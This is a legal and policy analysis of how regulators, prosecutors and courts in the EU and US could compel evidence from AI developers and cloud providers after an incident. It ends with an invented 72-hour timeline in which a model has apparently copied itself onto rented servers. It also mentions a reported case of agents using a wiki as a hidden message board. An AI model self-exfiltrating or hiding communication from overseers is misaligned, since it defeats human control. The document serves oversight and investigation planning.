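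Under the CLOUD Act, an American investigator can use the same court order for a US company's data centre in Virginia or in Malaysia. The Act doesn't create jurisdiction over a Malaysian company with no American business, and it doesn't override foreign law. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government demands that would conflict with European law, so a provider could face two incompatible duties.

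The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police send orders directly to American providers. Agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia are in force. The British agreement doesn't allow British authorities to target American persons, a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States. British police therefore couldn't use it to get Microsoft's records about OpenAI.

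Compute records are easier to send abroad than prompts or emails. The Stored Communications Act generally stops American providers from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government without an agreement between the two governments, but its ban on disclosing other records covers only disclosure to American authorities. A provider may therefore voluntarily answer a foreign request for records of chip-hours. The European Parliament and Council's e-Evidence Regulation, *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for Electronic Evidence* (2023), notes that some non-EU providers already accept direct requests for data other than content.

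### Ten days or eight hours under the e-Evidence Regulation

Before this regulation, a French prosecutor who wanted data from a cloud company in Ireland usually asked the Irish authorities to get them. The European Parliament and Council admit that this often takes so long that later leads have disappeared. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in every EU country except Denmark have been able to send a production order directly to a provider that offers services in the EU, wherever the data are stored.

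The provider normally has ten days to deliver the records. In an emergency it has eight hours from receiving the order, including nights and weekends. If an emergency order arrives in Dublin at 9 p.m. on Friday, the records are due at 5 a.m. on Saturday. At that point, the deadline for a one-day information request sent at the same time would still be nearly three days away under the AI Act's rule for counting time.

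The regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety. A threat to critical infrastructure also counts if its disruption would endanger people in that way, for example by seriously harming basic supplies. This is somewhat broader than the American test. An attack on a water company could qualify before anyone could name a patient or household at risk, though the freight company would still have to wait the ten days.

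Only criminal investigators can use these orders, so the AI Office can't. The conditions depend on the data:

| Data | United States | EU, under the e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details, type and length of service | Subpoena | Order from a prosecutor or judge, for any crime |
| Chip use, power and network traffic | Court order in a criminal investigation | Probably an order from a judge, for a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years or a listed offence |
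| Contents of the developer's files | Search warrant | Order from a judge, for the same crimes |
| Fastest route in an emergency | Voluntary disclosure, with no deadline | Compulsory, within eight hours |

The listed offences include illegal access to computer systems, so the stolen password in the freight case should qualify. If no human directed the model, a European prosecutor would have the same trouble as an American prosecutor in naming a crime. But an investigator can often open a case against an unknown person, and the password is a reason to look for one.

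If the investigating country requests chip-use records or content, it may also have to notify the authorities where the provider has its EU establishment or representative. Those authorities ordinarily have ten days to object. In an emergency, the provider must still deliver the data within eight hours, and the authorities have up to 96 hours to object to its use.

The regulation says that investigators should address the order to the data controller, which in data-protection law is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For the developer's agent transcripts on a rented disk, that is the developer. Investigators may go straight to the cloud company if they can't identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if asking the controller might harm the investigation, for example because they suspect the developer would delete the transcripts.

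The cloud company is the controller of its own customer and billing records, so an order for those can go to it from the start. Power readings from a server contain no personal data, and it isn't clear how the controller rule applies to them. The sensible reading is that an order for the readings should go to the company that made them for its own purposes.

Some providers might also object that the regulation doesn't cover them. It covers services that store or process data for users only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. Ordinary cloud hosting easily meets this test, but a company that rents out bare chips by the hour and wipes them afterwards could argue that it sells computation and that storage is incidental.

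An order also covers only data that exist when the provider receives it. Records delivered at 5 a.m. could show that the model's servers were busy at 9 p.m., but not whether they were still busy at midnight. To find that out, the investigator would need another order or the provider's help.

### Should cloud companies watch their customers?

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers, besides answering demands after an incident, keep standard records, check customers' claims about large training runs, and cut off customers who break the rules. Regulators could get high-level usage figures on request, such as the chip-hours used over a particular weekend, without first going to a judge. More detailed records would stay confidential unless an investigation required them.

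Suspending a customer's whole account is technically simple, but the provider usually can't tell which of the customer's jobs is the dangerous one. If a hospital's diagnostic software ran on the same account as a rogue agent, suspending the account would stop both.

Customer confidentiality is the main objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, and says that monitoring the content of confidential work might require advances in the hardware that protects it. It adds that harmful use might not always consume enough computing to stand out.

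The objection is much stronger against constant monitoring than against a demand for two servers' records after a break-in. Invoices and power readings reveal little about a company's customers, although a competitor could use them to work out when a developer was training its next model. Error rates also matter less in a single investigation. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate could be too high if every mistake leads a regulator to investigate an innocent customer, but an investigator with two suspect servers can repeat the measurement and compare it with the logs.

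Trusted hardware might eventually reduce the conflict. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use it to prove one fact about a program, such as which dataset it trained on, without revealing anything else about the program. In principle, a developer could also use it to prove that the servers were running an approved model. In 2024 nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

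*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises a more practical problem. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so a customer can divide a large job among several companies or countries. Comparing the totals would require a common format and someone entitled to collect them. A small deployment is even easier to move, because many sellers can supply 16 chips.

Some developers, such as Google and Meta, run their models in their own data centres instead of renting compute. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping duties to a company's internal cloud, so that it couldn't avoid them by arguing that its own research team isn't a customer. This would ensure that the records existed, but they would come from the developer itself rather than an independent company.

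The electricity supplier would still have an independent meter, and its readings could show whether a training run had kept a large site busy for a month. They would not help find one agent, because two servers with eight H200s apiece together draw at most about 20 kilowatts, or 0.02% of the load at a 100-megawatt site.

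## When a company refuses: enforcement, court challenges and rights

Most of the powers described so far work only if the company does something, such as exporting transcripts or opening an account for evaluators. Suppose the developer in the freight case refuses. In the EU, the Commission can fine it after a procedure that takes at least several weeks. In the United States, an agency usually has to ask a judge to order compliance, and the judge can then impose a penalty that grows every day. In both places, the company can ask a court to cancel the demand.

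### Fines for refusing the Commission

*Article 101* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for model providers that refuse to provide information or access to a model. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's other rules for model providers. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 doesn't contain those figures. They match the maximum fine in Article 99(5) for misleading information about AI systems, so he may have taken them from there.

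The Commission can't charge a model provider for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in a sentence about how to set the amount, but doesn't create a power to impose one. A court would be unlikely to infer that power from the mention. A longer refusal can justify a larger fine, up to the ceiling.

The Digital Omnibus (published on EUR-Lex) gives the AI Office new powers over some finished AI systems, such as ChatGPT, but not over models themselves. The Office can order a company to retain data, inspect its business premises in the EU, and charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses to comply. If someone obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026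 as the start date for these powers.

Before the European Commission can fine a model provider, it has to send preliminary findings and consider the reply. The company has at least 21 days to respond and can write up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Under the Commission's July regulation, the company can also ask to see the case file. Even if officials sent their findings the day after a refusal, they would be unlikely to adopt a fine in less than a month.

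The European Commission can take more than a year to fine a company for deleting or withholding data. In March 2023 it inspected International Flavors & Fragrances, where an employee deleted WhatsApp messages about a competitor. Although the company admitted this, the Commission took 15 months from the inspection to fine it €15.9 million. The Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act, partly about refusing data to researchers, took almost two years and led to a €120 million fine. A company can challenge a fine under the AI Act in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. In competition cases, companies that appeal can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying.

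### Asking the EU courts to suspend a demand

A company that challenges a Commission decision must normally obey it in the meantime. To avoid that, it has to ask the president of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to suspend the decision. The company must show that its case isn't obviously unfounded and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court could rule. The judge then weighs that harm against the public interest.

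A dispute between the Commission and Facebook, now Meta, in a competition investigation is the best guide to how this would work for AI evidence. The Commission demanded every document from certain staff that contained particular search terms, including common phrases such as "for free" and "shut down". The terms matched 729,417 documents. The Commission threatened a penalty of €8 million a day, which competition law allows.

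| Date | Step | Days since the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2020 | The Commission demands the documents by 15 June | 0 |
| 12 June 2020 | It extends the deadline to 27 July | 39 |
| 15 July 2020 | Facebook asks the court to annul and suspend the demand | 72 |
| 24 July 2020 | The judge suspends it provisionally | 81 |
| 29 October 2020 | The judge decides what Facebook must hand over meanwhile, and how | 178 |
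| 24 May 2023 | The General Court upholds the demand | 1,115 |
| 26 February 2026 | An adviser to the higher court recommends rejecting Meta's appeal | 2,124 |

The General Court of the European Union's *Order of the President of the General Court* (2020) records that Facebook agreed in August 2020 to provide 645,459 of the documents, or 88%, leaving the rest in dispute. Because Commission officials have a duty of professional secrecy, the judge rejected the argument that giving them confidential business documents would in itself cause irreparable harm. He found that disclosing sensitive personal data, such as letters to doctors, could cause such harm, because officials can't forget what they have read. HSF Kramer's *Handle with care* (2020) explains that those documents had to go into a virtual data room, a secure online space open to as few investigators as possible.

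An AI developer that objected to handing over trade secrets would get the same answer. It could argue that model weights are different because anyone who stole the Commission's copy could use it forever. But it would have to show that theft was likely, not just possible, and the Commission could avoid the argument by examining the weights on the developer's own servers. Personal data would matter more if the Commission wanted transcripts from a public chatbot. These contain details of people's illnesses and politics, so a judge might well insist on a data room.

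The provisional suspension is the bigger problem for an investigator in a hurry. A judge can grant one before hearing the Commission, just to have time to read the papers. In Facebook's case it came nine days after the application and lasted 97 days. A developer with a deadline 39 hours away would have to apply that night, and the judge might suspend the demand the next morning. The Commission could reduce the risk by demanding the forty transcripts it needs most in a separate decision, so that a dispute over thousands of others wouldn't delay them.

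### Refusal in the United States

A company can petition the FTC's commissioners to cancel or narrow a civil investigative demand within 20 days, or before the reply is due if that is sooner. The petition suspends the deadline for the disputed parts, and the agency's rules give the commissioners 40 days to decide. Even a demand with a three-day deadline could therefore go unanswered for 43 days before the agency asked a judge to enforce it.

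Judges seldom refuse to enforce an agency's demand for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if it falls within the agency's authority, is definite enough, and seeks reasonably relevant information. A company that disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose daily fines or jail an executive until the company complies. State attorneys general use a similar process in state courts.

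| Dispute | What the authority wanted | Outcome | Time from demand or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | Data from Donald Trump's account, under a warrant | Twitter complied after a contempt ruling | 23 days |
| Lavabit, 2013 | One email user's data, and later the service's encryption keys | Lavabit gave up its keys under a daily fine, then closed | 40 days |
| Apple, 2016 | Software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone | The FBI got in another way, and no court settled the dispute | 41 days |
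| ExxonMobil, 2016–2018 | Documents on climate change, for Massachusetts | The state's highest court upheld the demand | 2 years |
| Boehringer Ingelheim, 2009–2018 | Documents on a patent settlement, for the FTC | An appeals court ruled on the last papers, which the company called legally privileged | 9 years |

When officers want one customer's data, they usually send the warrant to the provider, which finds and exports the data, rather than search its servers themselves. In the Twitter case, a judge issued the warrant on 17 January 2023. Twitter was due to deliver by 27 January, but it wanted the court to decide first whether it could tell Trump about the warrant. On 7 February the judge gave it until 5 p.m. that day and set a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay, doubling each day after that. Twitter finished 51 hours late and owed $350,000.

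The judge's doubling fine worked in about two days, but prosecutors had taken three weeks to get to that point. They could have saved about ten days by getting a hearing the morning after the deadline passed.

When a judge ordered Lavabit's owner to hand over the company's encryption keys, he delivered them as an 11-page printout in four-point type, which was practically unreadable. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied an electronic copy. A developer could do much the same by exporting agent transcripts as thousands of scanned pages, so an order for AI evidence should name the file format.

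### When delay is worth more than the fine

A company deciding whether to stall can compare two sums. One is the value of the delay. The other is the expected cost of the fine, in today's money:

expected cost = chance of a fine × amount ÷ (1 + annual discount rate)^years until payment

Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the evidence would lead the authority to suspend a model that earns €200 million a week in profit. Each week of delay is worth an expected €100 million to the company, or about €14 million a day. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the company puts the chance of being fined that amount in two years at 50% and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine has an expected cost of 0.5 × 600 ÷ 1.21, or about €248 million.

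| Penalty | Cost to the company | When stalling stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum fine under Article 101 | €248 million expected | Never, once the delay passes 17 days |
| A fine of 0.3% of turnover (€60 million) | €25 million expected | Never, once the delay passes two days |
| The 5% daily penalty for AI systems | €2.7 million a day | Never: a day's delay is worth €14 million |
| €50,000, doubling daily as for Twitter | €25.6 million on the tenth day alone | On the tenth day |

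Under a fixed fine, a company that has already stalled for 17 days has no financial reason to stop stalling. The Commission set the fragrance company's fine at 0.3% of turnover before halving it for cooperation, so the second row is more realistic than the first. The EU's daily penalty is also weak, because 5% of a day's turnover can be much less than a day's profit from the model in question. A doubling fine would exceed €600 million in total on its 14th day.

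The gain from refusing can exceed the penalty by even more when a company is about to sell shares. If it planned to raise €50 billion and a bad finding would cut the price by 5%, delaying the finding until after the sale would be worth €2.5 billion. Hiding an incident from investors could be securities fraud, so only a reckless company would be tempted to try this.

Most companies wouldn't refuse openly, even if it made financial sense. A refusal would alarm customers and might persuade the Commission to restrict the model under Article 93. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered their information requests. But a company that expects the evidence to be damning has the strongest financial reason to stall, and it can do so without refusing outright, by asking for an extension, querying the definitions and sending the wrong logs first.

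### A hearing before compliance

An American company can also argue that a demand violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The court struck down the ordinance by five votes to four because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied.

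A law that let an agency take weights "immediately, on request" would probably fail for the same reason. *Patel* still allows fast access, because the court required an opportunity for review without saying how long it had to last. An administrative official can conduct the review instead of a judge. The justices also suggested that an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. For AI evidence, the equivalent is to freeze the logs and hash the weights at 9 p.m., hold a video hearing at 11 p.m., and open the files at midnight if the company loses.

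Courts make an exception to the warrant requirement for inspections of closely regulated industries. In *Patel* the court counted only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), these inspections must still serve a substantial public interest, be necessary to make the regulation work, and follow rules that limit the inspector's discretion.

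AI developers would be hard to bring within the exception for closely regulated industries today. The first American frontier-safety law took effect only in January 2026, and the court in *Patel* held that being subject to licences, taxes and hygiene rules was not enough to qualify hotels. Supporters of inspection would answer that the court considered whether an industry poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare, and that a model able to hack into hospital systems poses more risk than a scrapyard. That argument might succeed after years of detailed regulation, but an investigator shouldn't rely on it now.

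An older case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), supports a safer approach. The Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but they can get one without evidence of a crime if the inspection follows reasonable standards set by law. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner first. A legislature could create a similar warrant for AI incidents, so investigators in the freight case could get one even though nobody can name the criminal.

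Demands for users' logs are more vulnerable to court challenge than demands for a developer's own test transcripts. In January 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies hand over details about their hosts every month. He found that the companies had their own Fourth Amendment interest in their customer records, and that the city was probably asking for far too much. An agency that demanded every ChatGPT conversation from a given week would face the same objection.

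### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

Weights are also property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the government's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto could claim compensation for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, knowing that the government might disclose it.

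An evaluation on the developer's own servers under a duty of secrecy is therefore unlikely to be a taking. The Supreme Court said in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings. Publishing the weights, or giving them to a competitor, would be much closer to a taking, because a trade secret loses its value once others can use it. Keeping a copy in a government vault falls somewhere between the two. But the usual remedy is compensation afterwards, so a company with a takings claim would struggle to block an urgent order. That compensation could be very large, which gives a government a good reason not to copy weights it only needs to query.

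American companies can't refuse to hand over documents by claiming the right against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that the right belongs to individuals. EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel facts and existing documents, but not answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. Officials can therefore demand transcripts and ask which checkpoint was running, but can't demand an answer to "Why did you fail to assess this risk?" *Orkem* would give a developer little help in withholding weights, because they already exist when officials request them.

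A company would do better to argue that a demand is disproportionate, meaning that it goes further than its purpose requires, but even this argument has done badly so far. In the Meta case, the court's adviser concluded that the Commission needn't justify each document separately and that the number of documents doesn't by itself make a demand excessive, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they follow it, a request for forty named transcripts should be very hard to attack. A request for a full copy of the weights would be much easier to attack if officials only wanted to see whether the model deletes bookings.

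### Governments that exaggerate an emergency

Officials who can get evidence within hours could also use that power to take a competitor's secrets, punish a critic or read users' conversations. To justify this, they may claim that a model has escaped control. The company can't easily disprove this claim, for the same reason that outsiders couldn't disprove the developer's Friday statement.

In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills, saying that a strike would endanger troops in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and the owners got their mills back. A court can't return model weights in the same way, because officials could keep a secret copy.

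In May 2025 the FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a group that had reported on advertisements appearing next to extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand 87 days later, finding that the agency was probably retaliating against the group for its journalism. The FTC appealed. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on military uses of its models. The threat shows that officials have already considered using emergency industrial powers to control a model, although the dispute did not arise from an incident.

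Several safeguards would make abuse harder. The times in the table are rough estimates for an authority that has prepared in advance.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge, on call day and night | Demands based on an invented emergency | 15 minutes to 3 hours |
| A chance for the company to object, with the evidence frozen | Demands that are far too broad | 2 to 12 hours |
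| A narrow written purpose | Searching for unrelated offences or particular users | Under an hour, plus a new order for each new purpose |
| A record of every access, which investigators can't edit | Secret copying | Almost none |
| Review within days, and deletion | Keeping evidence after the emergency | None before access |

All five together would add less than a day, and probably about four hours if the judge heard the company by video. An emergency that is still killing people might justify hearing the company's objection only afterwards, but going to a judge takes so little time that there is hardly ever a reason to skip it.

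Court review after a handover is a good safeguard for documents. If the EU courts annul a demand, the Commission has to remove the documents from its file and can't use them as evidence, as the General Court of the European Union noted in Facebook's case. Such review protects model weights much less, because deleting the official copy doesn't show that no other copies exist. A judge should therefore require stronger reasons to approve copying the weights than to approve remote queries to the model.

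A national judge who authorises an AI Office inspection under the Digital Omnibus may check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary. The Commission can demand access to a model without any judge's approval. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what evaluators do, so someone else, perhaps a court officer, would have to keep the record.

### Who may see the evidence

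Evidence that a company is compelled to give an authority doesn't become public. In the EU, *Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. The AI Office may use information it collects about an AI system under its new powers only for the Act's purposes. According to the Digital Omnibus's recitals, officials need the company's agreement to move information between AI Act and Digital Services Act cases. The AI Office therefore wouldn't automatically have access to the documents that X had to keep about Grok.

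After the Commission sends its preliminary findings about a model, outside lawyers and technical experts for the company under investigation can normally read the whole file, under strict terms that forbid them to show it to their client. A customer that volunteers a log is treated as having agreed to this access. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional cases, so a small testing firm that depends on the developer for work might prefer to wait for a formal demand before handing anything over.

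The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* lets DIGIT decide whether to send incident reports to other government bodies. DIGIT may consider how severe the incident is, whether the risk continues, trade secrets and national security. The reports stay exempt from the state's public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which could save a day or two of negotiating how to transfer a report. But the section covers only reports and risk summaries, which may be just a few sentences long, and not the transcripts behind them.

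Federal investigators' freedom to share evidence depends on how they obtained it. The FTC can share material from a civil investigative demand with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. Grand jury evidence is much harder to share. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's civil lawyers need a court order to see it. Grand jury secrecy rules don't generally cover what officers seize under a warrant, so an investigator who expects to need a regulator's help might choose a warrant over a grand jury subpoena.

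An outside verifier, such as a university laboratory or a non-profit that tests models, has no power to demand weights, logs or compute records. It can ask the developer for access, but the developer's contract may restrict what the verifier publishes. It can also work for an authority as an appointed expert, but must then keep what it learns confidential. The freight company, by contrast, can sue. If it doesn't know whom to sue, it can name an unknown defendant and ask a US judge for an early subpoena to the cloud provider. This usually takes days or weeks.

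A verifier can still check some claims without seeing confidential files. Suppose the developer publishes the Tuesday transcript to prove that a contractor gave the order. If the authority received hashes of the files on Friday night, it can publish the transcript's hash, and anyone can test whether the transcript has changed since then. The check takes minutes and reveals nothing that the developer hasn't already published. Only someone with access to the full set of files could check whether the developer had left out a second transcript.

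## A worked timeline: the first 72 hours under current law

At 18:00 Brussels time on Friday 22 January 2027, a government outside the EU announces that an American developer's model has copied itself onto rented servers and is still running there. The government cites the escape to justify taking control of the country's data centres. It names the developer and the cloud company but publishes no server addresses or logs. The developer says it is still checking. An investigator wants to know whether the claim is true.

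For simplicity, this invented case involves a model that is on sale in the EU and has systemic risk. Its developer is based in San Francisco and counts as large under the state laws. The American cloud company has a representative in Dublin who receives European orders. Nobody has reported an injury. The timeline uses the law as it stood in December 2026, plus New York's RAISE Act, which took effect on 1 January 2027.

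| Mark | Brussels | New York | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Friday 18:00 | Friday 12:00 | Friday 09:00 |
| Hour 8 | Saturday 02:00 | Friday 20:00 | Friday 17:00 |
| Hour 24 | Saturday 18:00 | Saturday 12:00 | Saturday 09:00 |
| Hour 72 | Monday 18:00 | Monday 12:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| Day 15 | Saturday 6 February, 18:00 | 12:00 | 09:00 |

American investigators have a whole working day ahead of them, while most officials in Brussels are going home.

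### The earliest lawful steps

No law puts one person in charge of all the evidence, so four groups of officials start separately.

| Track | Earliest lawful step | When | When the law requires delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Information request to the developer | Hour 1 | Midnight on Monday, hour 78 |
| New York and California | Call to the developer, then a subpoena from an attorney general | Hours 1 to 6 | No fixed date; usually two to four weeks |
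| US criminal investigation | Call to the developer, then a warrant application | Hours 1 to 8 | At once, after a judge signs the warrant |
| Cloud provider | Preservation letter and a request for emergency disclosure; a European production order | Hours 1 to 4 | Hour 12 under an emergency European order; otherwise ten days |

**AI Office.** If the office sends a one-day request on Friday evening, or even late on Sunday, the answer is due by the end of Monday, because EU periods start on the next working day. If nobody at the office starts work until 9:00 on Monday, the deadline moves to the end of Tuesday, hour 102. Having no staff over the weekend delays the compulsory answer by only 24 hours, but the office also loses any voluntary answers the developer might have given in the meantime.

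The office can also use the weekend to consult the AI Board, as it must before evaluating a model. The Board isn't due to meet until early March, according to Uuk, so the office would have to consult it in writing. If the Commission then adopts an access decision on Sunday evening with a four-hour limit, the developer has until 4:00 on Monday, hour 58, to comply. The Commission probably can't use the AI Act to force the developer to give access any sooner.

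EU officials may already have some access of their own. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the model in this case were one of those, ENISA could test on Friday night whether it tries to copy itself. The result would help show whether the claim is plausible, but not what is running on a particular server. An employee who had seen the logs could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions.

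**New York and California.** New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. The government's announcement probably doesn't start this period, because a claim without evidence gives the developer few facts to base a belief on. If the developer's engineers discover at 14:00 on Saturday, Brussels time, that a copy of the model has left the company, the New York report is due at 14:00 on Tuesday, hour 92. California's 15 days end on Sunday 7 February, a day after the last mark in the timeline.

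Quite possibly, neither report is due. Nobody has been hurt, so the definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which match California's, would probably make the escape reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer.

Outsiders may also find it hard to establish when the developer knew. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks that its agents were using an Austrian wiki as a message board when the company confirmed it on 5 September.

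State officials can at least phone the developer. Large developers had to register by 1 January, EconoTimes reports, so DIGIT, New York's new AI oversight office, should have three contacts on file. DIGIT may have few staff to make the call, since *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire only in September. If the developer files a report in California, the state may pass it to the federal government, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal database.

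### If both companies cooperate

The developer first checks its network records. If it limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying a trillion-weight model would have taken 44 hours, so the transfer should be easy to spot. The records also show the address that received it.

Without an address, the cloud company can still narrow its search by looking at chip rentals. Even compressed to one byte per weight, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H200 chips to hold it in memory, so the company can list the accounts that recently started renting eight or more. These will be far fewer than all its customers.

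The developer can't consent to a search of the suspicious account, because somebody else rented it. The cloud company could still hand over records voluntarily under the American emergency rule. It may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own property, which could apply if someone paid for the servers with a stolen card.

The best test of the claim is to compare hashes. The developer hashes its weight files, and the cloud company or the police hash the files on the suspect servers. If two hashes match, a copy of the model is there. A mismatch proves much less, since compressing the weights changes every hash. Experts would then have to compare the weights directly, or run both models on the same prompts.

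| Track | Hour 8 | Hour 24 | Hour 72 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Written answers, if somebody in Brussels has asked | Network records and a few transcripts | Remote access to the model | First evaluation results |
| New York and California | A briefing by telephone | A written summary | The main transcripts | Most of the remaining records |
| US criminal investigation | Logs that agents copy at the developer's office, with its consent | Hashes and access logs | Transcripts for the whole week, and interviews | A reconstruction of the escape |
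| Cloud provider | Account details and hours of use | Traffic records and a comparison of hashes | A copy of the servers' disks | A search for related accounts |

Several authorities will be asking the same engineers for the same files. A sensible developer would prepare one set, hash it and send each authority a copy, but even a company willing to cooperate may lose much of Friday working out which authority is entitled to which files.

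### If both companies contest every demand

Suppose now that the developer and the cloud company keep their records but hand over nothing without a fight.

The warrant is then the fastest way to the developer's logs. A prosecutor who starts writing at noon in San Francisco might finish by 17:00, hour 8. If a judge signs by early evening, officers can enter before 22:00, hour 13, and have the first copies an hour later. If they miss the 22:00 cut-off, they normally have to wait until 6:00 on Saturday, hour 21. The developer's engineers don't have to help the officers read the files.

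All this depends on evidence of a crime, and the government has announced only an escape. Evidence of a stolen card would probably be enough, but without something like it, prosecutors may still have no warrant on day 15.

If a European prosecutor can open a criminal case and sends an emergency order to Dublin at 22:00 on Friday, the cloud company must hand over its records by 6:00 on Saturday, hour 12. The company could reply that the order doesn't qualify as an emergency because nobody's life is in danger. If the prosecutor accepts that, the ordinary ten-day deadline applies, and the records are due by Monday 1 February.

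Ignoring the order could cost the cloud company up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*. The company must also secure the data immediately, according to the law firm Heuking (2024). If the prosecutor isn't ready to demand the records, a European preservation order keeps them for 60 days. Prighter's *EU e-Evidence Regulation* says the authority can extend this by 30 days.

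The AI Office has much less leverage that weekend. On Monday the developer can ask for an extension, send a thin reply or ask the EU's General Court for a provisional suspension. Facebook's suspension lasted 97 days. A fine would come too late to matter. The Commission inspected the shopping platform Temu in Ireland in December 2025 under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. By August 2026 it had reached only a preliminary view that Temu had failed to hand over information, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

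| Track | Hour 8 | Hour 24 | Hour 72 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing: a one-day request has six hours left | A thin reply, or a court case |
| New York and California | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Written objections to a subpoena |
| US criminal investigation, with evidence of a crime | A finished warrant application | Copies of the developer's logs | Some transcripts that investigators can read | Most of the relevant transcripts |
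| US criminal investigation, without it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud provider | Nothing: the European order has four hours left | Account and usage records, if the emergency order holds | The same | The same, or records under the ten-day order |

### How firm the estimates are

These are the times to the first useful records, not to a finding.

| Track | Cooperative | Contested | What rests on statute | What rests on judgement |
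|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 4 to 102 hours | 58 hours to more than three months | The deadlines at hours 58, 78 and 102 | How fast the company volunteers answers, and whether a court intervenes |
| New York and California | 8 hours to 15 days | Four weeks to two years | Only the reporting deadlines | Everything else |
| US criminal investigation | 6 to 48 hours | 14 hours to never | The ban on most night-time searches | Writing the application, and whether there is probable cause |
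| Cloud provider | 2 to 12 hours | 12 hours to three weeks or more | The eight hours and ten days | Whether the case is an emergency, and how long a US court takes |

The low estimates assume that somebody with technical knowledge is at work when the announcement comes. The 58-hour figure also assumes that a court would accept a four-hour limit and a weekend consultation of the Board, an assumption nobody has tested. The high estimates for contested demands come from disputes about other kinds of evidence, such as Facebook's documents, Twitter's account data and ExxonMobil's papers on climate change. A judge might well move faster if a model had escaped its developer's control.

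### What an official could say at each hour

The middle column assumes that the claim turns out to be true.

| Time | If the companies cooperate | If they contest everything |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A government has made this claim without publishing evidence. The developer has neither confirmed nor denied it. | The same |
| Hour 8 | Someone rented servers that received a very large transfer from the developer. We don't know what was in it. | The claim is unverified. We have told the cloud company to keep its records. |
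| Hour 24 | The servers hold a copy of the model. We don't know who or what put it there. | If the European order worked: the servers were busy on Friday night, but we don't know what they were running. Otherwise: the claim is unverified. |
| Hour 72 | The transcripts suggest that the model copied itself. We are still checking whether a person told it to. | The same as at hour 24. The developer's deadline hasn't passed, so its silence tells us nothing. |
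| Day 15 | We can explain what happened on these servers. We can't rule out copies elsewhere. | With a warrant: roughly what we could have said at hour 72 with the companies' help. Without one: no more than at hour 24. |

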